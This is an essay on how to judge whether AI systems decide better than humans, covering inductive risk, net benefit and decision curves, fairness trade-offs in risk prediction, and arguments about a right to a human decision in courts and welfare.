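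Suppose selling a poisonous batch of the drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe one. Selling then makes sense only if the batch is more than 99.9% likely to be safe. If shipping faulty buckles is only four times as bad as scrapping good ones, shipping makes sense above 80%. An inspector who is 90% sure that each batch is fine should therefore ship the buckles and throw away the drug, even though the evidence is equally strong in both cases.

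Rudner thought that scientists often make these judgements without noticing. Someone who tests a hypothesis at the usual 5% significance level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of announcing an effect when there is none, and Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about that figure. The Manhattan Project scientists set off the first atomic bomb on the hypothesis that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Rudner wondered how probable they had required that hypothesis to be, and whether they had considered the question in that form at all.

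Philosophers now call this problem inductive risk, a term that Carl Hempel introduced. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas extended the idea to choices that scientists make well before they accept a hypothesis, such as which methods to use and how to interpret their data. One of her examples is research on whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer in animals. If toxicologists demand stronger statistical evidence, they raise fewer of the false alarms that would burden industry with needless regulation, but they also miss more real effects, which would harm public health. Douglas concluded that they should decide how much evidence to require partly by how much each of those consequences matters.

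### Reporting probabilities instead

The best-known reply is that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting it, and leave other people to decide what to do. Richard Jeffrey, who made this reply in 1956, imagined a doctor about to give a child a polio vaccine and a vet about to give the same vaccine to a monkey. Karaca (2021) explains in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* that both need to know how likely it is that the vaccine is free of active virus, but they have different amounts to lose if it is not. A scientist who simply declared the vaccine safe or unsafe would create a needless conflict between them.

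Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and so has made another judgement about whether the evidence is strong enough. This doesn't seem to follow, because someone can offer 95% as a best estimate without treating it as settled. Daniel Steel's version, which Karaca quotes, is more convincing. Scientists have to accept some data, some background knowledge and a statistical model to calculate a probability at all, and a mistake about any of these could do harm. Katie Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

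Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) argue in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* that inductive risk adds nothing to the familiar point that scientists can be wrong. They think researchers can set standards of evidence on scientific grounds, and that letting social values set them instead will encourage wishful thinking and make disagreements harder to resolve. This is a serious objection to a toxicologist who asks for less evidence when she likes the political implications of a result.

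But it doesn't help anyone who wants to rank deciders. A scientist can assign a hypothesis a probability of 93% and stop there, while an emergency department has to admit the patient or send him away. Uygun Tunç and Tunç themselves distinguish standards of evidence in science from those in practical decisions, and Jeffrey agreed that anyone who acts on a probability must weigh the possible mistakes. He and Rudner disagreed about whether the scientist should do the weighing, but neither thought a doctor could avoid it.

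An AI developer could follow Jeffrey by building a system that outputs only probabilities, so that each hospital can choose its own cut-off. Karaca argues that values enter before that choice. He studies binary classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes, such as cancer and no cancer. Developers train such a program by adjusting it to make the total weight of its errors on past cases as small as possible. The data alone do not determine which of many possible programs they should choose, so they need to assign a weight to each kind of error while they are still building the program. A developer who counts every error equally, even without thinking about it, has set the ratio of these weights to 1.

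This argument is weaker for the many programs that learn to estimate probabilities, because users can apply a cost ratio afterwards. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, thinks that some arguments of this kind are too quick, but agrees that values enter once developers put their methods into practice. For example, a developer with limited data might have to choose between more reliable estimates for patients at around 5% risk and for patients at around 50%. A hospital that treats patients once their risk reaches 5% would find the former more useful, so the choice is hard to make without knowing roughly which mistakes the hospital considers serious.

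### Putting both kinds of error on one scale

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a way to include the relative harm of missed cases and unnecessary treatments in the score itself. They began with the threshold probability, the lowest risk of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. Suppose a patient's threshold is 5%. Among 100 people with exactly that risk, 5 are ill and 95 are healthy. Treating them all is only just worthwhile, so the benefit to the 5 ill people must equal the harm to the 95 healthy ones. Each missed case is therefore as bad as 95 ÷ 5 = 19 unnecessary treatments. In general, a threshold of pt implies that a missed case is (1 − pt)/pt times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

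Net benefit uses that ratio to convert false alarms into the same unit as ill patients found:

> net benefit = TP/N − FP/N × pt/(1 − pt)

TP (true positives) is the number of ill patients flagged, FP (false positives) is the number of false alarms, and N is the number of patients. At a threshold of 5%, the clinician scores 90/1,000 − 180/1,000 × 1/19 = 0.0805, and the AI scores 80/1,000 − 45/1,000 × 1/19 = 0.0776. The table gives the scores at four thresholds, along with the score for flagging everyone. Flagging nobody always scores 0.

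| Threshold | Cost ratio | Clinician | AI | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.088 | 0.080 | 0.091 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.0805 | 0.0776 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.045 | 0.069 | −0.125 |

A score of 0.075 means that the AI is as useful as a test that finds 75 ill people among 1,000 patients and raises no false alarms. The ranking of the clinician and the AI reverses at a threshold of about 6.9%, which corresponds to treating a missed case as 13.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The last column allows a comparison with treating everybody. If a missed case is more than 72 times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic does better to treat everybody than to rely on either the clinician or the AI, so it hardly matters which of them decides better.

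Critics object that the threshold is subjective. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, answer that researchers need only a range that covers what reasonable doctors and patients might want, not a single correct value. Their example is men with raised levels of PSA, a protein that can indicate prostate cancer. A urologist who would biopsy at most ten men to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. Some of his colleagues might go down to 6% or 7%, but he thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. He also can't imagine many patients refusing one at a risk above 20%. So the researchers compare tests at thresholds from 5% to 20%.

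In their hypothetical study, 25 of 100 such men have a dangerous cancer. If doctors biopsy every man, they find all 25 cancers and perform 75 needless biopsies. If they use a new blood marker to choose whom to biopsy, they find 22 cancers and perform 50 needless biopsies. Missing three cancers to spare 25 men a needless biopsy is worthwhile only if a missed cancer is less than about 8.3 times as bad as a needless biopsy, so the marker helps only at thresholds above about 11%. A statistical model in the same example does better than both options at every threshold from 5% to 20%, so doctors can prefer it without agreeing on how bad a biopsy is.

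If the reasonable range for the imaginary screening clinic is also 5% to 20%, the AI is better in part of that range and the clinician is better in the rest. The AI might be the better choice for a patient who hates medical procedures, and the clinician for one who would put up with a lot to avoid a missed illness.

Researchers have begun to use net benefit to evaluate machine learning. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* applies it to programs that screen patients for opioid misuse, at thresholds from 5%, where a missed case counts as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, to 50%, where the two count equally. The measure is limited to decisions with two options, although Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026) extend it to a continuum of decisions in *The continuous net benefit*. It also assumes that people act on the threshold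 they have chosen. Vickers and colleagues mention the anxious doctor who recommends a biopsy even when the predicted risk is low.

The size of a difference in net benefit also depends on an arbitrary choice of measure. *Decision curve analysis revisited* points out that researchers could equally well calculate net benefit for untreated patients, by crediting a decider for each healthy patient cleared and subtracting a penalty for each ill patient missed. At a threshold of 10%, the AI's lead over the clinician is 0.005 on the usual measure and 0.045 on this one. The ranking is the same on both, so net benefit can still support a claim that the AI is better at that threshold.

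### When the weights stop mattering

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect that people are considering and better in at least one. The bullet that Hammond and Adelman found for the Denver police dominated the old one. If the AI at the screening clinic had missed 8 patients and raised 150 false alarms, its weighted errors would have totaled 8r + 150, which is less than the clinician's 10r + 180 whatever the value of r. People who disagreed about r would still have to agree that the AI was better on these two kinds of error.

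An AI that gives each patient a risk score might reach those figures without any improvement in skill if the clinic lowered the score at which it flags patients. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of ill patients caught against the share of healthy patients flagged at every possible cut-off. A more skilful decider has a higher curve, while one that is only more cautious, and so flags patients at lower scores, is further along the same curve.

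The clinician could also change how readily she flags patients. If told to flag only those she feels sure about, she might catch 80 ill patients with only 40 false alarms, while the AI originally caught 80 with 45. The figures in the first table therefore don't show which of the two is better at telling ill patients from healthy ones, because they reflect both skill and a choice about how cautious to be. A hospital can often change that choice with an instruction.

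Dominance also applies only to the kinds of error that people count. An AI can make fewer total misses and false alarms than doctors and still miss more of the deadly cases, so a hospital has to count deadly misses separately.

### Equal skill, different cut-offs

Many studies report that algorithms beat experts because the experts' average result lies below the algorithm's curve. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms*, point out that this can happen even when every expert is exactly as skilful as the algorithm. Suppose that two doctors and a program share the same curve, on which the share of ill patients caught is the square root of the share of healthy patients flagged. The first doctor is reluctant to raise an alarm, so she flags 4% of healthy patients and catches 20% of ill ones. The second is more worried about missing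 an illness, so he flags 64% and catches 80%. On average they flag 34% of healthy patients and catch 50% of ill ones, whereas the program would catch about 58% when flagging the same 34%.

If the two doctors see similar patients in equal numbers, together they flag 34% of healthy patients and catch 50% of ill ones. If the program flags the same 34% of healthy patients, it catches √0.34, or about 58%, of ill ones. Each doctor does exactly as well as the program would at the same cut-off. The program seems more skilful because the comparison averages two points on a curve that bends, and because the doctors differ on how bad it is to miss an illness.

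Feng and colleagues treat the gap as an illusion. It is one as a measure of skill, but a public health service might reasonably see it as a real loss. Two patients with the same risk get different treatment depending on which doctor they see, and if both doctors used the program's cut-off, they would catch more illnesses without raising any more false alarms. Kahneman and his co-authors would call this difference between doctors level noise. The service could remove it by giving the doctors a common cut-off, without replacing either of them.

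Feng and colleagues compared doctors one at a time to separate skill from caution. Their data came from a free programme in China of health checks for couples planning to conceive. Doctors judged whether each couple's pregnancy would be risky, and the researchers knew how the birth turned out. In the cleaned data, 5.38% of 1,137,010 couples had an abnormal birth outcome. The doctors were right about 73.6% of couples, while calling every pregnancy normal would have been right for nearly 95%. This doesn't make the doctors' judgments worse, because they flagged about 24% of couples out of a preference for raising many false alarms over missing every case.

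The researchers trained an algorithm on part of the data and drew its curve. For each of the 584 doctors who had seen more than 300 couples, they then estimated the share of abnormal births the doctor caught and the share of normal births the doctor flagged. These estimates are uncertain because even a busy doctor sees only a few dozen abnormal births. So the algorithm would replace a doctor only if a single point on its curve had at least a 95% probability of beating the doctor's true performance on both kinds of error. A point that is better on both is an improvement however the doctor weighs the two errors, as long as the doctor weighs them the same way for every patient.

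By this test, the algorithm would replace 269 of the 584 doctors, or 46%. When Feng and colleagues tested this mix of doctors and algorithm on held-back cases, the share of abnormal births caught rose from 22.6% to 33.2%, and the share of normal births flagged fell from 20.7% to 18.6%. This is fairly strong evidence that the algorithm was more skilful than many of these doctors, not just more or less cautious. It is weaker evidence that anyone should rely on the algorithm, because the mix still missed two thirds of abnormal births.

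The result also depends on whether the doctor or the algorithm is the default. Feng and colleagues made the doctors the default, so the algorithm took over only where it was clearly better. When they reversed this, and kept a doctor only if the doctor was clearly better, 6 or 7 of the 584 doctors kept their role, depending on the version of the test. The same data support replacing 46% of the doctors or 99% of them. For most doctors the evidence was not conclusive either way, so the researchers' choice of default decided the matter. By Rudner's argument, a sensible choice depends on whether it is worse to replace a good doctor or to keep a poor one. Oddly, in the main test, doctors who had seen more patients were more likely to lose their role, mostly because the researchers could measure their performance more precisely.

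The test assumes that each doctor weighs errors the same way for every patient. But a doctor might think that missing a problem would be especially bad for a couple who have already lost a pregnancy, and flag such couples at a lower risk. Her average would then fall below her own curve, for the same reason that the two doctors' average did, and the algorithm could seem to dominate her even if she understood the risks perfectly. Feng and colleagues show that if the weight given to errors can vary from patient to patient, a doctor with perfect knowledge of the risks could produce almost any pattern of errors. Comparing an algorithm with bail judges raises a similar difficulty if the judges have aims that the data omit.

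Feng and colleagues checked whether the doctors who raised more false alarms saw riskier patients, and found no strong evidence that they did. That is only slightly reassuring, because comparing doctors with one another shows little about how any one doctor treats different patients. The data also recorded each birth only as normal or abnormal, so a doctor who caught the most serious problems but missed many minor ones would look worse than she was.

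### Who bears the errors

Different people often suffer the two kinds of error, but so far every false alarm has counted the same, whoever suffers it. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives the example of a bank that designs an AI system to rule out risky borrowers, even if it also rules out some who would have repaid. The bank loses money on bad loans, while the applicants it wrongly refuses go without loans, so a system that balances the two errors well for the bank may not do so for applicants.

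Errors can also fall unequally on groups. Susienka discusses COMPAS, a program that predicts whether people will reoffend, which US courts have used in sentencing. It was more likely to label black people high-risk when they did not go on to reoffend (a false positive), and to label white people low-risk when they did (a false negative). The company that owns COMPAS rejects many of the criticisms, and Susienka remarks that much depends on which conception of fairness one uses.

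The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why such disputes are hard to settle. Three measures of fairness seem reasonable:

- **Equal precision:** among the people whom the program flags, the same share in each group go on to reoffend.
- **Equal miss rates:** among the people who go on to reoffend, the program fails to flag the same share in each group.
- **Equal false-positive rates:** among the people who do not reoffend, the program wrongly flags the same share in each group.

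If two groups reoffend at different rates, a program that wrongly flags some people and correctly flags others can't have the same precision, miss rate and false positive rate in both groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the program has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the program flags 350 of them. Since these 350 must be 60% of everyone it flags, it also flags about 233 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, or 47%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend and the program flags 210 of them, so it also flags 140 of the 700 who don't reoffend, or 20%.

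Chouldechova's identity gives the general rule:

> false-positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here b is the base rate (the share of the group who reoffend), v is the precision and m is the miss rate. If two groups have the same v and m but different b, their false-positive rates must differ. Better engineering can reduce all the errors, but the conflict disappears completely only if the base rates become equal or the program never flags anyone wrongly.

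The same arithmetic applies to human judges. Suppose a judge assesses the same 2,000 people and, like the program, misses 30% of those who reoffend in each group. Unlike the program, she wrongly flags 31% of those who don't reoffend in both groups.

| | Program | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend and are missed | 240 | 240 |
| People wrongly flagged | 373 | 372 |
| False-positive rate, first and second group | 47% and 20% | 31% and 31% |
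| Precision, first and second group | 60% and 60% | 69% and 49% |

The program and the judge make almost exactly the same number of each kind of error, so weighting one kind more heavily barely changes how they compare, as long as every person counts equally. They differ in who suffers the false alarms. The program is fairer if fairness means equal precision, while the judge is fairer if it means equal false-positive rates.

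There are reasons to use each measure. A man who would never have reoffended can complain that the program was more than twice as likely to flag him because of his group. But equalising false-positive rates usually requires a higher risk threshold for flagging people in his group. A member of the other group could then complain that he was flagged while someone in the man's group with the same risk was not.

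Anyone who claims that an AI system is "fairer than humans" therefore needs to say which measure they mean and give figures for both the system and the humans. Unequal false-positive rates in a program may matter a great deal, but they don't show that judges would treat people more fairly. Judges who assess the same groups must also produce unequal results on at least one of the measures, unless they make no false accusations. Similarly, a company that reports equal precision hasn't shown that its program is fairer than the judges.

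If a program dominates the judges in every group, with lower miss rates and lower false-positive rates, people in each group face less risk of either mistake, however the two are weighed. The gap between the groups could still grow. Suppose that judges wrongly flag 47% of innocent people in one group and 20% in the other, and a program reduces these figures to 40% and 5%. Innocent people in both groups are better off with the program, but the gap rises from 27 to 35 percentage points. Someone who cares most about the first group's rate of wrongful flags should prefer the program, while someone who cares most about the gap has a reason to prefer the judges.

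## The view that how and by whom a decision is made is part of its quality

People who weigh errors and consider how they are divided between groups are still comparing results. Suppose two tribunals reach the same result on each of a thousand disability benefit claims. One listens to each claimant and explains its ruling. The other sends a letter that says only "granted" or "refused". Many people would think the first tribunal decides better. They believe a decision can have process value, which is value that comes from how or by whom it was made, apart from its result.

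People who believe in process value think a good process is worth something even if a worse one would produce equal results. This value is easy to confuse with the practical benefits of a good process, such as hearings that catch mistakes and explanations that help people appeal. Those benefits show up in the results, so a full enough count of errors would include them.

### Plato's two doctors

*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, by the philosopher John Tasioulas, begins with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. The doctors who treat slaves rush from patient to patient, listen to nobody and prescribe by trial and error, with the confidence of a tyrant. The doctor who treats free citizens investigates the illness, discusses it with the patient and his friends, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Plato's speakers conclude that the second method is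 far better. Tasioulas thinks the first resembles that of a machine-learning system trained on a large dataset.

Some of the free doctor's advantage would show up in his results, because he learns from his patients and they cooperate more willingly. But Tasioulas thinks the patient also gains by taking part in his own cure instead of passively receiving it. The slave doctor is also human, so the passage is not an argument for human doctors in general.

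Tasioulas's other example is the choice of a life partner. A woman may reasonably believe that her parents, or a government data analyst, would choose better than she would, and still have reason to choose for herself. He leaves open how she should balance that reason against the risk of a worse marriage.

The example of choosing a partner shows that process can matter, but it doesn't carry over directly to courts. Someone choosing a partner wants to make the decision herself, whereas a litigant never decides her own case. Tasioulas therefore needs a separate argument for why a litigant should care whether her judge is a person or a program.

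### Conforming to the law and complying with it

Tasioulas's argument starts from a "thin" view of the rule of law, based on eight principles set out by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. For example, laws should be clear, public and fairly stable, and officials should apply the laws they have announced. Tasioulas chooses this view partly because it is the most favorable to AI. Human judges are sometimes tired, prejudiced or corrupt, so a machine could plausibly apply the announced rules more consistently.

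Tasioulas then distinguishes conforming to a rule from complying with it. Suppose the law grants a licence to anyone over 18. A clerk who checks birth certificates complies with the law, while a clerk who grants a licence to every tall applicant, and happens to be right each time, only conforms to it. Tasioulas mentions an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture, and a system called Lex Machina that predicts the results of US patent cases from details such as the names of the judges and law firms. A program like Lex Machina might rule correctly on every case in a test without applying patent law. Eugene Volokh thinks conforming is enough, and would evaluate an AI judge by how well its opinions persuade experts.

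The second clerk will go wrong as soon as a tall 16-year-old applies, but that is an objection about results, and better testing might deal with it. Tasioulas's own objection is about respect for rational autonomy, his term for a person's capacity to step back from desires and habits, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on the resulting judgement. Clear, public laws show respect for this capacity because people can use them to plan their lives. Officials respect it by applying those rules because they are the rules. Tasioulas argues that an AI judge could not fully respect this capacity in others because it would not have the capacity itself.

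Part of his case concerns explanations. A litigant may want to know whether the ruling has an explanation, whether she can understand it, whether it gives legal grounds instead of describing a computation, and whether those grounds actually produced the ruling. The last is the hardest to ensure. One program might rule against a tenant because her landlord's law firm usually wins, while a second program writes a sound opinion about her lease. The tenant could find no fault in the opinion, but it would still misstate why she lost.

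Language models can write legal arguments in ordinary words, so they provide legal grounds more readily than the pattern-detecting systems that Tasioulas mainly discusses. But a model, like a human judge, can also write an argument that had no influence on its conclusion. Tasioulas acknowledges the objection that judges' explanations are often rationalisations, and answers that human judges can at least give genuine explanations, which makes it reasonable to hope for them. This answer seems weak. A tenant who lost because the judge disliked her wanted the law to determine the result, and it is little comfort to her that the judge was capable of applying it. If engineers could show that a program's stated grounds determined its rulings, as they perhaps can with older systems built from written rules, the program would give her a truer explanation than that judge.

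### Someone who can answer for the ruling

Tasioulas's argument from answerability is harder to rebut, because it would still apply to a program with perfect explanations. A human judge commits herself to following the law and to the view that the law requires her ruling. Since she could have weighed the reasons and decided otherwise, she can take responsibility for the ruling, and the litigant can regard her as answerable for it. Being answerable in this sense means that she made the decision and stands behind it, not that the litigant can punish her.

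People seem to care how and by whom a decision is made even when they lose and think the judge was wrong, which may be one reason they want a court hearing when they have little hope of winning. Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reported that offenders she had worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm even if the human might make more errors. Dhami takes the opposite view, but Tasioulas thinks the offenders have noticed something of real value.

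Tasioulas accepts that the people who design a program, choose its training data and decide to use it have a vitally important responsibility for what it does, but he thinks this is different in kind from the responsibility of someone who decides an individual case. A minister can explain to the public why she approved a benefits program, but she can't tell a claimant whose file she has never seen that she considered the evidence and refused the claim.

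The distinction seems right, though it doesn't apply only to AI. A clerk who multiplies a claimant's income by a fixed percentage is accountable for the arithmetic and little else. So replacing the clerk with a program loses very little, while replacing a judge who must decide whether a parent is fit to keep her children could lose a great deal.

Tasioulas also values what he calls reciprocity. At a trial, the parties argue about what the law required of them, and a judge who is bound by the same law considers their arguments and responds. A jury extends this role to ordinary citizens. He thinks reciprocity is valuable largely regardless of whether the court reaches the right result, but it could lose its value if the court's rulings were systematically wrong or the laws grossly unjust.

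Despite these losses, he would consider letting AI replace judges for some tasks and work alongside them on others. He agrees that the losses must be weighed against more consistent rulings and greater efficiency, and expects the right choice to depend on the area of law, the values at stake and the resources available. He also describes how badly courts need help, citing backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. A litigant who waits ten years for a hearing gets little benefit during that time from having a judge who is answerable.

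Suppose a human tribunal wrongly decides 120 of 1,000 claims and an AI system wrongly decides 80. Keeping the humans gives all 1,000 claimants a judge who can answer to them, but produces 40 more wrong rulings. Tasioulas offers no way to calculate whether that is a good trade, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Appealing to high stakes doesn't help much, because they make both accuracy and accountability more important. A wrong ruling is far worse in an asylum case than in a parking case, but having a person who answers for the decision also seems far more important there.

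### The Better Decision Argument

Some legal scholars think objections like these show only that people have a claim to a better decision, which either a human or a machine might make. Aziz Huq gives the most thorough version of this argument in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which concerns government decisions that grant benefits or coerce people, such as those about welfare and bail. Because people already shape every program through its design and training data, Huq defines the right to a human decision as a right to have a human review the case after the program has classified it. He considers four possible grounds for such a right and finds none sufficient.

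The simplest argument against insisting on human decisions is about accuracy. People don't generally have a right to a correct decision in every case, since even proof beyond reasonable doubt allows some wrongful convictions. They can ask for a system with an acceptable error rate, and Huq thinks that programs often make fewer errors than humans at the predictive tasks both can do. Insisting on humans can therefore lead to more errors. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes under pressure from residents, and the human judgements that replaced it had a far lower success rate.

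A second ground is people's interest in taking part in decisions about themselves and giving their side. Huq doubts that taking part is valuable for its own sake, and points out that defendants usually act through lawyers. He also doubts that human deciders show people more respect. In a crowded welfare or criminal court, a powerful stranger may judge someone in a few minutes, in public, and may dislike them. Some people would find a program less humiliating. Others hope that a human will show mercy, but Huq replies that nobody has a right to mercy.

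Huq takes more seriously the case of someone who knows a fact the program missed. His example, from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq replies that people whose claims the program had correctly refused could also use a right to human review, and that reviewers can't reliably tell correct refusals from mistaken ones. In studies of probation officers, their changes to risk scores made the predictions less accurate. After the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges' sentences almost doubled in some places. Huq would prefer the agency to correct its data for everyone.

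To see what this reply depends on, suppose a program refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. A human reviewer grants 80% of the appeals from eligible people, but also 20% of those from ineligible people.

| Who appeals | Eligible people still refused | Ineligible people granted benefits | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Everybody | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| 60% of eligible people, 20% of ineligible people | 52 | 36 | 88 |

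If everybody appeals, human review doubles the number of errors, as Huq fears. But it also spares 80 eligible people a wrongful refusal, which is worth 180 mistaken grants if refusing an eligible person is more than 2.25 times (180 ÷ 80) as bad as paying an ineligible one. An agency that thinks it is five times as bad should keep the appeals. If eligible people are much more likely to appeal, as in the last row, total errors fall as well. Huq doubts that eligibility predicts who appeals so well, because he expects wealth and social class to affect it, and he may often be right. But the probation studies are weaker evidence against Taylor, because an officer who changes a risk score is usually relying on his own judgement, while Taylor could point to a mistake in the record.

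A third possible ground is that the state should give people reasons and treat them as individuals. Huq replies that governments often act without giving reasons, for example when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that a program's designers had reasons for building it as they did. But reasons for adopting a program don't justify refusing a particular person. Taylor wanted to know why she had failed the background check, and she couldn't have learned that from a general account of why the agency used such checks.

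Huq is more persuasive on individual treatment. Human judges also generalise from other cases, and engineers can give a program facts about the individual. But he distinguishes predicting what someone will do from blaming them for what they did, using an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A man's laptop screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. While he is out, he believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend who walks past believes it because it looks blue to her. If the screen was not blue, he was just unlucky, but she probably has a problem with her eyesight.

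Only the friend's evidence depends on what colour the screen actually was. Courts have reason to want such evidence before they hold someone liable, because a penalty imposed on statistical grounds doesn't give people an incentive to behave well. Huq thinks this interest in deterrence belongs to the state, not the individual, and that most government programs make predictions anyway. But someone a court punishes because people like him are usually guilty seems to have a complaint of his own, whatever the effect on deterrence.

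Finally, a right to a human decision might protect society as a whole. If programs make decisions very cheap, a government may use its powers more often. Officials may trust automated results too much, large organisations may gain more power over individuals, and the law may stop developing if judges no longer reinterpret it. Huq shares some of these worries but thinks an individual right is a poor remedy. Regular audits would catch more faults than reviews requested by scattered individuals, and letting each person request a review would do little to strengthen people who are weak against the state.

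Huq concludes that people might instead have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a program that uses sound data and respects due process, privacy and equality. He does not want programs to make decisions with an ethical component, or to predict qualities that nobody can measure properly, such as how much a teacher contributes. Tasioulas is discussing appeal judges, whose work is full of ethical questions, so Huq would leave most of that work to humans. They disagree mainly about areas such as bail and welfare, where a decision rests partly on a prediction but a person still has a lot to lose.

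### From a right to a better decision to "robophobia"

In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science, restates Huq's conclusion more broadly as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. He thinks that if machines do better in the respects that matter, there is at least an initial case against any right to a worse decision from a human. His example is eBay's automated tool for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who use it are apparently more likely to return to eBay than customers who never have a dispute. Coglianese suggests that people may eventually demand a right to a machine's decision.

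Woods goes further and treats much of the preference for humans as a bias, which he calls robophobia. He cites studies in which patients preferred a human provider even when told that the human was less effective. Woods would let people make that choice where they bear the consequences, but he thinks that others usually bear some of them too. He imagines a man named Alfred who prefers human doctors and so takes his child to one. Alfred also drives himself because he distrusts driverless cars, although he overestimates his own skill, and he ignores his bank's lending algorithm. His choices put the child, other road users and the bank's stakeholders at risk. Litigants who insist on a slower human process may likewise burden everyone else who uses the courts.

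Woods thinks that deciding better involves more than accuracy. A driverless car that never crashed but travelled at five miles an hour would be useless, and a bail program has to serve aims besides predicting who will reoffend. He adds that if people don't want to state what they are trying to maximise, perhaps because they don't know, an algorithm is the wrong choice.

The argument that these three scholars share runs roughly as follows:

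1. Anyone who objects to a machine decider must name something valuable that its decisions lack, such as accuracy, a hearing or reasons.
2. Human deciders often fail to provide it, and a well-designed machine could provide it.
3. The objection therefore supports a claim to decisions that have the valuable thing, whoever or whatever makes them.

The argument works for anything that people can describe without mentioning who provides it, but answerability, as Tasioulas understands it, can't be described that way. If Taylor wants the person who refused her to stand behind the refusal, no improvement to the program will satisfy her, so the second step fails. A defender of the argument must then say either that answerability has no value or that the machine's other advantages outweigh it. Huq leans towards the first answer when he suggests that the demand for human review may be little more than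 an aesthetic preference. He also says that words like "autonomy" and "dignity" are useful only when a fuller theory gives them content, and Tasioulas's later chapter tries to provide such a theory. Courtney Cox challenges the argument by questioning whether anyone can know which decision is better.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi argue that human failings don't by themselves justify handing decisions to machines. They say that machines decide in a fundamentally different way from people, not just with less bias. Machines often rely too heavily on what can be quantified, and they lack the moral and emotional judgement that decisions about people require. Solove and Matsumi also warn that people often review algorithms' output badly, so adding a human reviewer may not solve the problem.

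Much of this is compatible with the Better Decision Argument, since a program that ignores something important about a person makes a worse decision. But Solove and Matsumi are right that the second step contains two claims, that humans often fail and that a machine would do better. Evidence that judges are biased supports only the first, so anyone making the argument still has to show that a particular machine would do better.

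### Which process values a machine could provide

When people compare humans with machines, their standard can include any process value that either might provide. The table shows an attempt to do this for six process values.

| What a person may want | A requirement for any decider | What a machine may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| A hearing | It considers her evidence and arguments, which can change the result | Understanding from someone who could have been in her position |
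| Reasons | It gives the grounds that actually produced the result, in words she can follow | Nothing, if it meets the requirement |
| An appeal | A second decider with different weaknesses looks at the case again | Nothing, if it meets the requirement |
| Answerability | A named official must explain the system and correct its mistakes | Someone who made this decision and stands behind it |
| Reciprocity | It applies the same published law that she had to follow | A fellow citizen who is also bound by that law |
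| Making her own choice | It does not choose for her without her consent | The choice itself, though another human would take that away too |

Researchers can test whether a program gives people a real hearing by adding a relevant fact to a claimant's statement and seeing whether the result changes, then changing only the wording and seeing whether the result stays the same. They can't run this test properly on a human judge, who would remember the first version. A program might well pass, while a judge who makes up his mind before the claimant speaks doesn't give her a real hearing.

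A government might try to provide answerability by having an official sign every ruling a program produces. If the official reads the file and is free to disagree, a human is making the decision with a machine's help, and the claimant has someone who can answer for it. But an official who signs 200 rulings in an eight-hour day has an average of 2.4 minutes for each, so the claimant can complain to a named person who probably never considered her case.

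Hearings, reasons and appeals can therefore favour either a human or a machine. A hospital or court can check for them and may find that the machine does better. Answerability and reciprocity, in Tasioulas's sense, always favour the human. For anyone who values them at all, an AI judge can never match a good human judge in every respect. The AI judge could still be better overall if it made far fewer mistakes, but only for people who don't give these two values too much weight.

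### What people regard as fair

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments on whether the public sees AI judges as less fair than human judges. Participants read descriptions of legal proceedings and rated how fair the proceedings were. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the litigant had a hearing, and whether people could interpret the decision.

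Participants rated human judges as fairer than AI judges, a difference that Chen and his colleagues call the human–AI fairness gap. Giving litigants a hearing before the AI judge and making its decisions easier to interpret both reduced the gap. An AI judge with both features seemed to participants roughly as fair as a human judge with neither. That comparison favours the AI, but it is realistic where people now get a rushed human decision without a hearing and with hardly any explanation.

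The gap seemed to come mainly from participants' beliefs that a human would decide more accurately and consider the case more thoroughly. Doubts about whether the litigant could express her views, or whether the judge understood her perspective, mattered less. This complicates Tasioulas's reading of Dhami's offenders, who wanted a human even at the cost of more errors. If most people prefer human judges because they expect them to be more accurate, the preference might disappear once machines are clearly more accurate. But the offenders had been through the courts, while the experiments' participants were rating a description of someone else's case, so the experiments don't show that the offenders were mistaken about what they wanted.

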